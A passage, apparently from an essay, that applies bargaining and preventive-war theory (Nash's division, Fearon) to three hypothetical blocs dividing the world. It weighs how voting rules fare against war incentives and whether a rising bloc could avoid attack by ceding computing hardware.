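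A majority vote would now risk war. 75% of people would choose Y over Z, but Y gives Bloc 3 a utility of 0, and it expects 7.1 from a war. Plurality would choose X, which gives Bloc 3 only 2. The size-weighted sum would choose Z and keep the peace, but only by luck, because it ignores who would win a war. If Bloc 1 had the 90% chance of winning instead, it would expect 7.1 from fighting, but the sum would still choose Z, which gives that bloc 0.

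Peace remains possible when one bloc is far stronger, but that bloc largely sets the terms. Bloc 1 could choose kinder terms, though its bargaining position would not oblige it to. Giving 24% of the world to X, for example, would raise Bloc 1 to 2.4 and still leave the other two blocs better off than they would be after a war.

Bloc 1 might also foresee the change. Fighting at the original odds is worth 2.7 to it, while Nash's division will be worth only about 0.1 once Bloc 3 has its advantage. Unless the others could commit to giving it better terms, Bloc 1 would have a strong reason to fight while it still had a 40% chance of winning. Bloc 2 would have no such reason, since its utility under Nash's division would rise from 5.4 to 8.9.

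Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. He thinks the old European practice of compensating rivals for one state's gains might have worked this way. Bloc 3 could try something similar by placing part of its computing hardware under Bloc 1's control. Bloc 1 would have to be confident that Bloc 3 had no hidden reserves, and decide before its own chance of winning disappeared.
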